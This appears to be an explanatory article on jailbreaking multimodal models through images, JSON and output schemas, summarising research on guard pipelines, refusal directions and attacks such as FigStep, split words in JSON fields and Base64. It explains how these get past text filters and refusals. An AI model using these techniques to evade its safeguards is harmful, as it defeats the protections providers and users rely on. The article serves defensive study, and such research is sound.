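# Jailbreaks through images, XML and JSON: how they get past text-based defences, and the evidence

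## How models read images and structured text, and where defences look

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safety training or its provider's rules forbid. After a model learns to predict text in pretraining, safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Many providers also add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Much of this protection is designed for typed sentences. Current models also accept photographs, screenshots and data in machine formats such as XML and JSON, and some will return an answer in a format the caller specifies. A user can make a forbidden request through any of these routes, and a safeguard built for sentences may fail to recognise it.

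Most of the research has focused on images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) tabulated 65 peer-reviewed studies of attacks and weaknesses in models that take more than one kind of input, and 58 of them involved images or video. This count of papers is a poor guide to what attackers do in practice.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Suppose a school runs a tutoring assistant told not to give pupils finished essays. A pupil asks for an essay and the assistant refuses. She then uploads a photo of the same request written on paper, and the assistant writes the essay. This is a jailbreak because she found an input that got the assistant to do something its rules forbid.

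In prompt injection, a third party rather than the user plants instructions in material that a model reads on the user's behalf. For example, a man asks his email assistant to summarise his inbox, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to praise the sender's shop. The man asked for nothing improper, but he gets a bad summary.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the email case *indirect* prompt injection and uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user. Here, prompt injection always means an attack by a third party. The distinction matters to a defender because the user and the provider are on the same side against an injection, while a jailbreaker writes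 the whole message and can rewrite it after every refusal. A picture or a JSON file can carry either attack.

MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, defines jailbreaking more broadly to include tampering with a model's weights. The common strategies it lists include disguising or encoding a request and demanding the answer in a strict format such as JSON or a table.

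Researchers who test jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets an answer judged harmful. A model or a person judges the answers, and how far to trust those judgments is a separate question.

### The path of a text prompt

Deployed systems differ, but a well-defended one passes a typed question through five stages.

The user's message first goes to an input guard model, a separate classifier that takes in text, returns a label and can block the message. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), most guards learn to sort each input into one of a few broad categories, such as violence or cyber abuse. Each category includes both legitimate and harmful questions, so a guard that reacts only to the topic will also block questions from journalists and security analysts.

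*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a hard gate, in which a guard *g* labels each input *x* to a protected model *f*. If *g* labels *x* safe, the user gets *f*'s answer. If *g* labels it harmful, the user gets a fixed response. Both *g* and *f* receive the same input but may interpret it differently. An attack that works through format exploits this difference, and it succeeds only if *f* can interpret the input and *g* doesn't detect anything harmful in it.

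A message that passes goes into the chat template, a fixed pattern that joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message into one sequence. Special markers show whose turn is whose. NIST traces many of the security problems of these applications to data and instructions sharing one channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, the decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

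Next, a tokeniser splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token selects one row of a large table. The model computes with that row, a list of several thousand numbers called an embedding. The exact text can be recovered from its tokens, so a text filter could run before or just after tokenisation without missing any of it.

The safety-trained model receives the embeddings and produces its answer one token at a time. It refuses requests because of a learned tendency, not because they appear on a list of banned requests. That tendency may not extend to forms of input that were rare in safety training, even if the model can process them. This problem is called mismatched generalisation.

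An output guard checks the answer last, and designs vary in what it receives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An output-only classifier receives the response without the prompt. An exchange classifier receives the prompt first and then the response in batches of tokens, as the model generates them, so it can judge each batch in light of what the user asked. The team also trained probes, small classifiers that work on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each token) and don't need to process the text separately.

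### The path of an image

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. LLaVA-1.5 is the easiest one to follow because its makers published the whole design. It dates from 2023, which is old for this field, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how well current models resist attack.

Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 by connecting a vision encoder (CLIP ViT-L/14) to a language model (Vicuna) with a small two-layer network (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The encoder had already learned from captioned pictures to turn images into useful lists of numbers.

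The software pads an image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving 24 patches along each side and 576 in all. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives the same grid and total. Each patch is initially 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder compares the patches with one another and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. The connecting network then converts each vector into a new vector of 5,120 numbers, the length of a word embedding in the larger version of the language model. *X-LLaVA* (2024) records both vector lengths.

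The 576 vectors now have the same shape as word embeddings, and the system puts them in one sequence with the embeddings of the typed question. If the question is ten tokens long, the language model receives 586 vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the image vectors as additional prefix tokens, as if the picture were a stretch of prompt in front of the text.

The embedding of a typed word is a row in the table, and each row has a spelling attached. An image vector comes from the connecting network instead, and can fall anywhere in the 5,120-dimensional space, between the rows or far from all of them. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that these vectors do not correspond to language tokens, and that decoding them through the vocabulary yields nothing meaningful. The image is pixels before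 the encoder and vectors without spelling after it, so a text filter has no character string to read at any point on the way in, even when the picture shows only a typed sentence.

The model can still tell what an image shows. Neo and colleagues tested this on 4,318 photographs in which LLaVA-1.5 could name a particular object. They replaced the vectors at the object's position and their immediate neighbours (about 33 of 576 vectors on average) with an average vector that carried no information about the scene. The model then failed to name the object in 72% of the descriptions that had named it correctly before. They also decoded the image vectors at each layer of the language model and found that the vectors moved closer to vocabulary entries that fit the picture's content.

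So something like words does appear, but only deep inside the model, long after the input guard has checked the input. Activation probes can, in principle, read the model at that depth. The experiments used ordinary photographs of objects, so extending the result to typographic images, whose content is written text, is an inference. It is a modest one, because Liu and colleagues included questions about text in pictures in LLaVA-1.5's training data, and OpenAI's *Images and vision*, a guide for developers, states that the company's models can understand text in an image.

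Later open models keep the same design but vary the number of vectors per image. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) retains the sequence of encoder, connecting network and language model, and merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector. InternVL3.5 takes a larger image of 448 × 448 pixels, encodes it as a 32 × 32 grid, and compresses that to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a study of how to discard surplus image vectors, works with larger encodings of up to five groups of 576 vectors per image, or 2,880 in total.

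The companies behind closed commercial models also count images in patches. Anthropic tells developers that Claude processes an image in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each block as one visual token. The count rounds up on each side, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels counts as 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, which the company bills as 1,229 tokens. These pricing formulas don't show a model's architecture or what happens to a patch afterwards. It is certain that the LLaVA design doesn't turn the image into a text string, and a reasonable guess that the closed models don't either.

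A provider can use optical character recognition (OCR) software to turn text in an image into characters, which a text guard can then check. But someone has to add that step, and it helps only if the OCR extracts the same text that the model reads.

### XML, JSON and schemas

XML and JSON are two ways of writing data so that a program can find its parts. XML puts each item between an opening and a closing tag. JSON pairs names with values inside braces. A small travel booking looks like this in each:

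```
<trip><city>Lima</city><days>3</days></trip>

{"city": "Lima", "days": 3}
```

A language model has no separate mechanism for reading XML or JSON. The tokeniser splits brackets, quotation marks and tag names into tokens along with the rest of the text, and the model reads them as it reads prose. It has seen a great deal of both formats in pretraining and handles them fluently. Defenders can inspect every character, which makes structured text easier to check than images. But a request can still be hard to spot, because its pieces may be far apart, under innocent-looking names, among a lot of other data.

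Developers use tags in prompts to separate one kind of material from another. NIST lists wrapping the user's input in XML tags as one way to keep it apart from the system's instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on Anthropic's filters, includes a grading prompt for a judge that puts the answer to be graded between one pair of tags and refers to a list of expected topics between another. The prompt also tells the judge to examine everything inside the first pair, including nested tags, which is sensible because the graded text may contain tags of its own. Unlike an XML parser, which rejects a file that breaks its tag boundaries, a language model has only learned to respect those boundaries and usually does so.

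Models also exchange structured text with other software. To use a tool, a model commonly writes a short piece of JSON naming a function and the values to pass to it, and the tool's reply may also be JSON. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) note in *JSONSchemaBench* that the output in such applications is often processed by a machine, which needs an exact format. They gathered 9,558 real schemas, including 1,707 from a collection of function calls and others from cloud configuration files and a newspaper's systems. A provider can hardly treat JSON as suspicious when so much legitimate traffic uses it.

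A JSON schema is a machine-readable description of the fields and values that a JSON document may contain. It can specify the type of a value, the length of a list or the pattern that text must match. Developers can attach a schema to a request and require the answer to fit it, and OpenAI and other providers support this directly. The usual way to enforce a schema is constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format at each step of generation.

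An output schema gives the caller a second input besides the prompt. Suppose a schema has one field, *colour*, whose only permitted values are red, green and blue. If the prompt asks about the weather in Lima, a system that enforces the schema strictly will return one of those colours, because the schema rules out every other reply, including "I don't know". The caller also chooses the field names and permitted values, and that text can carry meaning. The schema is sent in a separate part of the request from the prompt, so a guard that receives only the user's message cannot check it. Ordinary chat windows usually have no place to enter a schema, so this route is mainly open to people who call a model from their own programs.

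### One request in three forms

A toy example illustrates all the routes. Suppose a provider forbids its assistant to discuss pancakes, and its only safeguard is a filter that blocks any message containing the word "pancake". The model behind the filter knows plenty of pancake recipes and has had no safety training on the subject.

| How the request arrives | What the filter receives | What happens |
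|---|---|---|
| As a sentence: "Write a pancake recipe." | The whole sentence, including the banned word | The filter blocks it |
| As a picture of that sentence, with the typed text "Please answer the note" | The typed text and a reference to an image | No match; the model gets the picture and can read the note |
| As JSON: `{"task": "recipe", "first": "pan", "second": "cake"}` | Every character, but never "pancake" in one piece | No match; the model can join the values |

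Searching the raw request more thoroughly does not reveal what an image shows. According to OpenAI's guide, developers can send an image as a web address, a file ID or Base64, which encodes a file's bytes as text. A filter that scans the whole request therefore finds an address, an ID or a long run of gibberish in place of the image.

A text filter misses a blocked word in an image because the word isn't in the text it receives. To catch it, the provider needs OCR or a guard that accepts images. If the word is instead split between two JSON fields, the filter receives both halves, and a guard that processes the fields together would catch it without OCR or image support.

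Real guards are models rather than word lists, and most would at once recognise a word split into "pan" and "cake", so the toy example makes the JSON route look easier than it is. But real guards still have this weakness. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got past a trained input classifier by scattering fragments of a harmful request through program code. The model then put the request back together.

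Checking the model's answer can often catch harmful content however the request was disguised. But in the same tests, attackers got models to replace sensitive terms with harmless ones, and an output-only classifier, which did not have access to the question, classified the result as harmless. The exchange classifier is meant to prevent this. Attackers found 13 serious breaches in about 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. Against the exchange classifier they found 2 in about 226,000, roughly half the rate. Two breaches are too few for a reliable comparison, and the two systems protected different Claude models, though the team doubts that the difference in models mattered much.

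Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, on very hard science questions. It normally scored 74.2%, but its score fell to 32.3% when they put the questions through one of the attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. With another of these attacks, it fell only to 49%. They take the difference as a sign that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

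## Why safety training on plain text may not carry over to other formats

An attack that disguises a request, whether in a picture, a data file or an output schema, works only if three things are true at once:

attack succeeds = (the model decodes the request) AND (no guard blocks it) AND (the model does not refuse)

Suppose the provider has now trained the assistant to refuse pancake questions. The photographed note asking for a pancake recipe will work only if the model reads the note instead of just describing a piece of paper, no guard runs OCR on the photo and blocks it, and the model fails to apply its refusal training to what it reads.

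In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent OpenAI's models 32 harmful requests in Base64 and asked for replies in Base64 too. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% and unclear answers to 91%, because it could not decode the requests. GPT-4 could decode them, and it answered 34% and refused the other 66%. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran a small guard model over the replies to one of their picture attacks. It flagged most of the harmful replies and rarely flagged a refusal.

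### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a model that refuses a plain request may answer a disguised one.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training does. GPT-4 probably learned Base64 from its pretraining text, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in Base64.

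Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can add an instruction that looks harmless but is hard to follow while refusing. When Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, it answered 22% of the harmful requests. When they replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting, it answered 6%. The test used 32 requests, so these figures represent 7 answers and 2. The difference fits the explanation, but its size is uncertain.

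The Base64 result involves more than mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests when only the request was encoded, 6% when only the reply was, and 34% when both were. Wei and colleagues suggest that the words a model has already written help steer it towards a refusal, and that encoding the reply weakens this effect.

The two causes apply to the three channels in different proportions:

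- Images mainly involve mismatched generalisation. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, note that models which accept images typically inherit their refusals from the underlying language model and get little safety training of their own, because unsafe images are harder to collect than unsafe text.
- XML and JSON inputs probably involve it too, since most safety training presumably uses requests phrased as a person would type them.
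- Output schemas work more through competing objectives, since an ordinary refusal would break the format that the caller asked for, and constrained decoding would block it outright.

Attacks do not always fit neatly under one of these two causes. Wei and colleagues list JSON output under mismatched generalisation, but in their results they label one attack that demands JSON as "style injection", which they class under competing objectives. GPT-4 answered 34% of requests under that attack, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 9%. Some weaknesses fall under neither cause. Jain and colleagues point out that image encoders can inherit an older flaw, in which tiny pixel changes mislead the encoder about what a picture shows.

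The evidence for mismatched generalisation is indirect. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could only design attacks based on the hypothesis and see whether they worked. Stronger evidence comes from Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. It resisted every role-play attack they tried but answered 38% of the requests in Base64, so the role-play training had not protected it against Base64 attacks.

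Those models are now outdated. Azulay and colleagues tested six models from 2025 and 2026, allowing five attempts at each request. Using a cipher written in plain text, they obtained harmful answers to between 5.7% (GPT-5.2) and 89.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) of requests. The gap in safety training has nearly closed in some models but remains large in others.

This explanation has long been popular, but few studies have tested it directly. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), an early survey, used both causes to explain multimodal jailbreaks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that attacks that fail separately may succeed when combined, because the combination is further from the training data.

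Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, give a reason to be cautious about any single explanation of why jailbreaks work. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. On kinds of attack included in the training data, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three of the five open models and at least 70% for the others. On a kind of attack left out of training, it was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Different kinds of jailbreak therefore seem to produce different patterns in a model's activations. All the attacks were text, and the models were small and are now old, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about images.

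### Safety that depends on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the opening of a reply and leaves the rest much as it was after pretraining. Their account is a more precise version of Wei and colleagues' earlier remark about words already written.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which had no safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then forced the base models to start their replies with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The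 base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so a few opening words were enough to make them look safe.

To locate the effect of training within a reply, Qi and colleagues used a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the KL divergence:

D(k) = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here x is a harmful request, y_<k is the part of a harmful answer before token k, and each π gives a model's probabilities for the next token. D(k) would be zero if training had not changed these probabilities at position k. D(k) was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

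Ordinary training methods are likely to teach a model to refuse at the start of an answer but not partway through. People who write example answers seldom write one that begins by helping with a crime and then stops to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never trained to recover from one. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

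A JSON object begins with a brace, which is not how a trained refusal begins, so a model is probably less likely to refuse when its answer must be JSON. This explains much less about images, because a model that receives a picture and replies in free text can still open with "I cannot". If it doesn't, something must have gone wrong before it began its reply.

Later studies suggest that the shallowness is real but can be reduced. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a signal of harm remains inside the model far into a reply. The signal is weak at the reply's own tokens but becomes clear when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a common training method with one that presents its material in stages, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between token positions 20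 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with the common method and 9.0 with the staged one, so the staged training gave deeper protection.

### Refusals inside vision-language models

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether adding vision weakens the refusals that a model learned on text. The researchers tested ten open vision-language models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using 472 harmful requests that models generally refuse when typed. They combined different images with different typed questions to separate the effect of the image from that of the text.

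The ten models refused between 79% and nearly 100% of harmful requests typed without an image. Adding a harmful picture changed the refusal rate by 5 percentage points or less in seven of them. The rate fell by 13.8 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11.4 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and rose by 10 in Qwen3-VL-2B. The study did not compare each model with the text-only model it was built from, so it cannot rule out that adding vision weakened refusals somewhat. It does show that attaching a picture has no consistent effect by itself on how often these models refuse.

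Moving the harmful content out of the typed text made a much larger difference. In the last two columns below, the typed text is a neutral request for the steps of the activity shown in the image.

| Share of requests refused | Harmful request typed | Harmful text in an image | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
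| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| Average of all ten models | 92.6% | 87.5% | 65.3% |

All ten models refused harmful text in an image more often than a harmful picture without words. Part of this difference may not be a safety failure, because a picture is vaguer than a sentence and the judge recorded only whether the model refused, not whether its answer was dangerous. Still, Li and colleagues found a matching difference inside the models.

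Researchers searched for individual neurons that cause refusals by replacing a neuron's activation with its average on safe requests and checking whether the model became less likely to refuse. They then silenced the neurons they had found and searched again, in case others had taken over. For typed requests, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. Silencing these cut refusals of direct harmful requests by 43 points on average. The same search with harmful images found zero to nine neurons, and silencing those had no consistent effect.

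Silencing the text neurons also cut refusals of harmful images, by 20 points on average under the neutral question. So refusals learned on text do carry over to images, but through neurons that respond less reliably to images. The pattern was the same in models that their makers describe as multimodal from the start and in those with vision added later. Li and colleagues caution that safety for images may be spread across many neurons, in which case a search for individual neurons would miss it.

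Other researchers look at whole patterns of activation. To find a *refusal direction*, they average a model's activations over requests it refuses, average them again over requests it accepts, and subtract:

d = μ_refused − μ_accepted

The more closely a new input's activations align with d, the more the model's internal state resembles one that leads to a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing this component stops the model from refusing and adding it makes the model refuse. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) reviews later work that found several such directions instead of one, so a single score is a simplification.

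Harmful images activate the direction, though usually less than harmful text does. *V-DEAL* (2026) measured it in six models given harmful videos with harmless questions. The scores were higher than for harmless text and usually lower than for openly harmful text. Azulay and colleagues similarly found a strong signal for harmful text and a moderate one for harmful images in Qwen3-VL-32B. When they replaced the harmful object in a picture with a harmless one, the signal nearly vanished, even though the scene still implied the original object. In a smaller model of the same family, words for the dangerous object remained prominent in the later layers after the swap. These results suggest that a model can recover the harmful meaning without the refusal signal, which would allow an attack to succeed, but the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

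The strongest evidence that refusal transfers well from text to images comes from D'Incà and colleagues. They computed refusal directions from text alone and used them to amplify a model's existing tendency to refuse when it received an image. In most layers of three models, this made the model refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. It also caused many mistaken refusals. At one layer, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the safe images.

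The researchers traced the mistakes to an offset that shifted image activations along the refusal direction whether or not the image was safe, which hid the difference between safe and unsafe images. They estimated the offset by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, then subtracted it. Unsafe images then lined up with refused text, and safe images with accepted text. The activations already contained the information needed to refuse, but the models used it poorly.

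An offset of this kind might also explain why a blank image can make a commercial model refuse more often. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) attached a blank image to harmless requests that sounded harmful, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%. The model refused 2% of neutral requests with or without the image. Nobody has shown that an offset causes the higher refusal rate, but the result contradicts the idea that images always weaken refusal.

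A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identified one direction in the models' activations for "this request is harmful" and another for refusing. Pushing Llama 3 along either direction made it refuse harmless requests, but in Qwen2 and Llama 2 the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Teaching a model to recognise harmful images may therefore not be enough without also training it to refuse when it recognises them, which is one argument for including images in safety fine-tuning.

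### Whether risk grows with ability

Leaving guards aside, the chance that a disguised request succeeds is

P(success) = P(decodes) × P(does not refuse, given that it decodes)

A disguised request succeeds only if the model decodes it and then doesn't refuse it. Suppose a weak model decodes 10% of disguised requests and never refuses them, so the attack succeeds 10% of the time. A stronger model decodes 90% and refuses half of those, so the attack succeeds 45% of the time. A third model decodes all of them and refuses 95%, so the attack succeeds 5% of the time. As models become able to decode more disguised requests, safety training has to reduce the share of decoded requests they answer.

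Wei and colleagues argued that greater scale could make mismatched generalisation worse. Their main example was that GPT-4 was more vulnerable to Base64 attacks than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was not safer overall, as the two models were vulnerable to different attacks. The most effective role-play attack got answers to 97% of requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% from GPT-4.

Azulay and colleagues also expect some attacks to work better as models become more capable. They hid harmful requests in picture riddles. Qwen3-VL-235B misunderstood 70.4% of them and refused 12.4%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood 67.8% and refused 25.8%. Both models avoided harmful answers mostly because they failed to solve the riddles, so a model with the same safety training that was better at solving them would presumably give more harmful answers.

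Comparisons between related models don't support a general rule. In Li and colleagues' results, Qwen3-VL refused 56.3% of harmful pictures at 2 billion parameters, 89.2% at 8 billion, and about the same share at 32 billion. The larger InternVL3.5 model did slightly worse than the smaller one. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of harmful pictures, but its "thinking" variant, which reasons before it answers, refused only 50.8%.

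Results for Google's models also show no clear trend. The picture riddles succeeded on 52.2% of requests with Gemini 3 Flash and 6.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack that requires the model to infer a missing word from the surrounding picture succeeded more often with Pro (48.6%) than with Flash (32.8%). These models may differ in safety training as well as ability, so none of the comparisons isolates ability.

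Risk plausibly grows with capability where attacks fail mainly because the model cannot decode the request. A provider that relies on such failures should expect to lose that protection with the next model. Where models can already decode the request, the outcome depends on how far their refusals extend, so risk does not necessarily grow with capability.

Wei and colleagues also concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is hard to avoid for a guard that checks inputs, since it can't flag a request it can't decode. A guard that checks outputs may need much less ability. Azulay and colleagues caught most of the harmful replies with a guard of only 0.6 billion parameters, which worked because the replies were in ordinary language.

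## Requests written as text inside images

The simplest way to send a request through an image is to write it in the picture and type something harmless alongside it. For example, a user might send a system built like LLaVA-1.5 the photographed note asking for a pancake recipe and type "Please answer the note".

The text filter receives only those four typed words. Making it stricter would not help, because people send the same words with photographs of homework, letters and forms. The vision encoder receives the picture, but it was trained to match pictures with captions, not to refuse requests. The language model is the first component to receive both the words and the picture, so unless an output guard checks the answer later, only the model's refusal can stop the request.

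### FigStep

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known form of this attack. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, but it covers models from 2023 and 2024, so its success rates are out of date.

The researchers had GPT-4 write 500 harmful questions, 50 on each of ten topics restricted by OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, and reviewed them by hand. For each question, they made an image of text that presented the request as an unfinished piece of writing, and typed a neutral prompt asking the model to complete it. They tried each question five times on each of six open models, judged the answers by hand, and counted a question as a success if any attempt worked. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when they typed the questions instead.

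The average combines three different situations. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on the language model Vicuna-13B had little safety to begin with, answering 83.4% of the typed questions and 85.2% of the pictures. Another version, built on the more carefully safety-trained Llama-2-Chat, went from 23.8% to 82.6%, which is much better evidence that the picture got past a refusal. CogVLM rose the most, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its low starting figure mostly reflects how badly it handled text-only questions. It often replied that the image did not contain the answer when there was no image.

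Gong and colleagues then took the attack apart, using 50 of the questions and three of the models.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All the words of the attack, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| The attack's picture with no typed text | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| The question in a picture, with typed text asking for an answer | 0% | 26% | 4% |
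| The full attack | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The fourth row is the simplest form of the photographed pancake note, and it did worse than typing on two of the three models. Putting the words in a picture was therefore not enough without the completion task. That task exploits competing objectives, because a model that has started to finish a piece of writing is less likely to refuse than one that has to answer a question. The completion task was weaker when everything was typed, so the attack relied on both the image and the task.

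To find out why, Gong and colleagues compared how the models represented harmful and harmless questions. They had GPT-4 write harmless counterparts to the harmful questions on three topics, then plotted the model's last-layer vector for each query in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, typed harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups, even when the typed text included all the words of the attack. The groups overlapped when the questions were shown as images. The researchers concluded that training had aligned the image vectors with the meaning of text but not with the safety rules for text.

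This fits the weaker refusal signals that later studies measured for harmful images. But a t-SNE plot shows a pattern without measuring it. Overlap also cannot be the whole explanation for CogVLM, because its questions did not separate in either format.

OpenAI's models were harder to attack. On 50 questions, FigStep succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-4V and 48% against GPT-4o, compared with 18% and 28% when the questions were typed. OpenAI had said it used an OCR tool to look for harmful text in images sent to GPT-4V. When the researchers split the harmful phrase across several pictures, so that no single picture contained it, the rates rose to 70% for GPT-4V and 62% for GPT-4o. That is consistent with an OCR check that examined each picture separately, although the researchers could not inspect OpenAI's system.

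### How later models respond to FigStep

These results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Three of FigStep's ten topics are legal, financial and health advice, which a model may answer without causing much harm. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage*, reported GPT-4o's results by topic from one experiment. FigStep succeeded on 30.6% of questions overall, with about 85% on the three advice topics and about 7% on the other seven. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FC-Attack*, tested FigStep on 50 requests from a different collection, AdvBench, and it succeeded against GPT-4o on only 2% of them. It failed on every request against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and InternVL-2.5, but succeeded on 62% against LLaVA-Next.

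Newer models generally resist FigStep better than the original six, but unevenly. Azulay and colleagues cite evidence that typographic attacks are becoming less effective against frontier models. Small open models are still vulnerable. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 28.0% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 15.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

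### When typing works better than a picture

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that, for two of the four models tested, attacks worked better as typed text than as images of the same words. If refusals learned on text transferred poorly to images, the images should have worked better.

The researchers, from the network company Cisco, took 1,000 harmful prompts from the public collection SALAD-Bench. They sent each as typed text and as black letters on a white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with a neutral typed instruction. They call the attack typographic prompt injection, but the user supplied the image, so it is a jailbreak in the sense used here. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three models from 2025.

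| Attack success rate | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Image, 20-pixel letters | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Image, 10-pixel letters | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 8-pixel letters | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 6-pixel letters | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |

Two features of the test raise all the success rates. The researchers tested the three commercial models with the provider's usual guardrail filters turned off. The judge, GPT-4o, counted an answer as a success if it contained any information useful for the harmful purpose, even with warnings attached.

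The prompts were harmful requests that already contained text jailbreaks. About 23% of them came from GCG, a method that searches for a string of odd-looking characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. GPT-4o complied with 76.4% of the GCG prompts when they were typed and 4.9% when they were shown as images. GCG prompts made up roughly half of the typed prompts that GPT-4o complied with, and accounted for more than half of the drop in compliance from text to images.

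One possible reason is that such strings depend on their exact tokens, which an image does not reproduce. If this were the only reason, the other models should show a similar drop, but Qwen3-VL complied with 71.6% of GCG prompts as text and 72.9% as images. It may have answered the requests even without the added strings, but the study did not test them without the jailbreaks.

GCG prompts don't account for the whole drop. On the largest group, ordinary jailbreak prompts written in sentences, the success rate against Claude also fell, from 42.8% to 21.0%. On prompts from TAP, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another answers it, the rate against GPT-4o fell from 71.2% to 38.4%. Perhaps these two models respond more cautiously to instructions in pictures than to typed ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the effect an implicit defence.

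The results show that turning a working text jailbreak into a picture can weaken it, but not that a plain request is safer as a picture. When Li and colleagues tested plain requests on ten open models, the models refused slightly fewer of them when the text was in an image. Against GPT-4o or Claude without filters, a picture of a text jailbreak was a worse choice than the typed version. Where a text filter would have blocked the typed version, a picture with a 16.4% success rate could still be the better option.

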